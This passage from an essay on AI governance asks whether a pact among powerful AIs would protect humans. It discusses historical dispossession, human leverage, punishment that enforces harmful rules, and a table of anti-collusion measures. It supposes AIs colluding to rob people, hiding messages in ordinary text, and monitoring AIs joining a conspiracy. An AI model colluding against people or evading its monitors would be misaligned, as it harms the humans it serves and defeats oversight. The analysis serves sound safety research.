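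*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs could respect one another's property but not ours. Similarly, someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds and so confirm that an AI that robs humans won't rob other AIs. A party that can neither punish the AIs nor provide anything they would miss gains nothing from such a peace.

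In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that AIs might exclude only those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that newer models will eventually make every AI obsolete, so each has a reason to oppose that rule. Their opposition could protect weaker AIs as well as people. But this reason applies only to AIs that expect to become obsolete and care about it. An AI that values each year at 90% of the year before gives a loss 20 years away only 12% of its weight. Developers might also keep upgrading some AIs indefinitely, which Filan expects to be easier than upgrading people.

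Assadi also disputes the colonial comparison. He points out that conquerors rarely took everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. He accepts that British settlers in Tasmania came close to destroying a whole people, but says the technological gap was exceptionally large and the two sides had no law in common. He argues that AIs could share our law from the beginning.

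The Cherokee, a people of the south-eastern United States, are a harder case for Assadi. They had treaties with the American government, and had adopted modern farming and a system of government similar to the American one. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties and forced the Cherokee out. Assadi calls this irrational, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and the wars with them became more costly. But white Americans did not conclude that they would be next. Even the earlier policy, which Assadi considers economically rational, was meant to take most of the tribes' land. Similarly, people could survive under a peace among AIs and still lose most of what they own.

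*Might law save us from uncaring AI* identifies this kind of clear dividing line as the main danger. When everyone can see the line, each member of the stronger group expects the others to join in robbing the weaker group, and the robbery looks like a special case that threatens nobody else. The post therefore recommends having many kinds of AIs and mixtures of humans and AIs, all under the same laws. Assadi adds that denying AIs any rights would sharpen the line between AIs and people.

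### What could bring people inside

People could keep some **leverage** over the AIs. Assadi notes that insurgents can do serious damage to a much stronger opponent, and people might also control power stations or chip factories that the AIs need. To deter an attack, the expected damage would have to exceed what the AIs could gain from it, even as they grew stronger. *If Anyone Builds It* doubts that this could last, and compares human rule over superhuman AIs to a city whose laws put mice in charge. Shrinking leverage can also cause a war, as any expected shift in power can.

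**AIs that value people** might protect them even if people were useless and harmless. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that an AI that wants people to flourish would in principle be much better for them than one that only trades with them. Developers do not yet know how to instil such values reliably, but not every member would need them. If D and E were willing to fight for people, A, B and C would have to defeat both first, so people might be safe as long as the members that care about them were strong enough to make an attack too risky.

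The founders could also make people members of the pact, so that an attack on any person counts as a breach. People could best insist on this while they still own the machines. But the other members would have to keep the promise after people had lost the power to insist on it, and the League of Nations failed to protect Ethiopia, a member, when Italy invaded in 1935.

An automatic device could make the promise to people more credible, but people would have to check how it worked. *If Anyone Builds It* doubts that they could tell a trustworthy design from one made to cheat them. The member AIs must also be unable to remove people's protection later, so a single rule against attacking anyone would be safer than a separate clause about humans, which they could delete without weakening their own protection. A ban on attacks would still not stop AIs from lawfully buying up land and electricity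 until people could no longer afford them.

### Rules that harm everyone

Punishment can also make members enforce a rule that none of them wants. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, even one that does not help the group. Members have to follow the rule, punish those who break it, and punish those who fail to punish.

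Suppose a rule requires each agent to spend 1 a round on driving people off their land, and the others take 4 from any agent that refuses. Refusing saves 1 and loses 4, so every agent complies. They would do the same if the rule were to guard people's land. Whether the rule does any good doesn't affect an agent's choice, because an agent that refuses alone gets punished without ending the rule. A member that loses a vote faces the same pressure. If A, B and C outvote D and declare E's new data centre a breach, D must help punish E or become the next target.

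Second-order free riders, whom Henrich and Boyd (2001) also describe, follow a rule but leave others to punish those who break it. They would make harmful rules less stable if there were no penalty for failing to punish. Treating that failure as a breach deals with them in a pact to rob people just as it does in a peace pact.

*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes an experiment in which people played a public goods game altered so that contributing was destructive. When the game allowed punishment, some players contributed anyway and tended to punish those who didn't.

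According to *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, human societies end up with helpful rules because groups compete, and those with better rules grow faster or attract imitators. A single pact among all powerful AIs would have no rival group, so a harmful rule could last much longer.

### Cooperation and collusion

Hendrycks warned that AIs able to unite against an attacker could also unite against people. Zarov and colleagues' agents worked well in teams but put almost nothing into a pool that benefited everyone. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) defines collusion as undesired cooperation. Collusion is most stable when a few parties meet repeatedly, can observe one another and can credibly punish cheating, and a peace pact depends on the same conditions.

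Idowu and colleagues survey how people fight cartels and how designers could adapt those methods to AI. They cover penalties, rewards for confessing or informing, monitoring, changes to market rules, and independent oversight. Some of these measures would also weaken a peace pact.

| Measure | How it hinders collusion | Likely effect on a peace pact |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding or changing agents' identities | Agents cannot form lasting partnerships | Members cannot tell whom to punish |
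| Restricting messages | Agents find it harder to plan together | Members find it harder to share evidence |
| Delaying information | Agents cannot check whether partners keep a bargain | Members notice attacks later |
| Replacing agents often | Newcomers do not know the secret arrangement | Future punishment deters less |
| Rewarding the first to confess | Each conspirator fears betrayal | Members learn of planned attacks |
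| Monitoring from outside | Overseers are likelier to notice a conspiracy | Members get better evidence of breaches |

Only the measures in the last two rows help with both problems, though each has weaknesses. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might make false reports about rivals, punish informers, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. One proposal for pricing algorithms would compensate the first firm to leave a cartel if the others retaliate. People could similarly protect an AI that reveals a plot against them, but only if they were strong enough.

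Overseers also have to distinguish harmful collusion from useful cooperation, which Idowu and colleagues call the boundary problem. Harsh penalties for all coordination could make agents too cautious to cooperate even when it helps everyone. A pact could make the distinction easier by allowing only a few kinds of coordination, such as sharing evidence of an attack and carrying out published penalties, and by letting people inspect the records. But agents can hide messages in ordinary text, and they may interact millions of times a day, too often for people to check everything. Overseers would need other AIs to do most of the monitoring, as Brin proposes, and those AIs could join the collusion.
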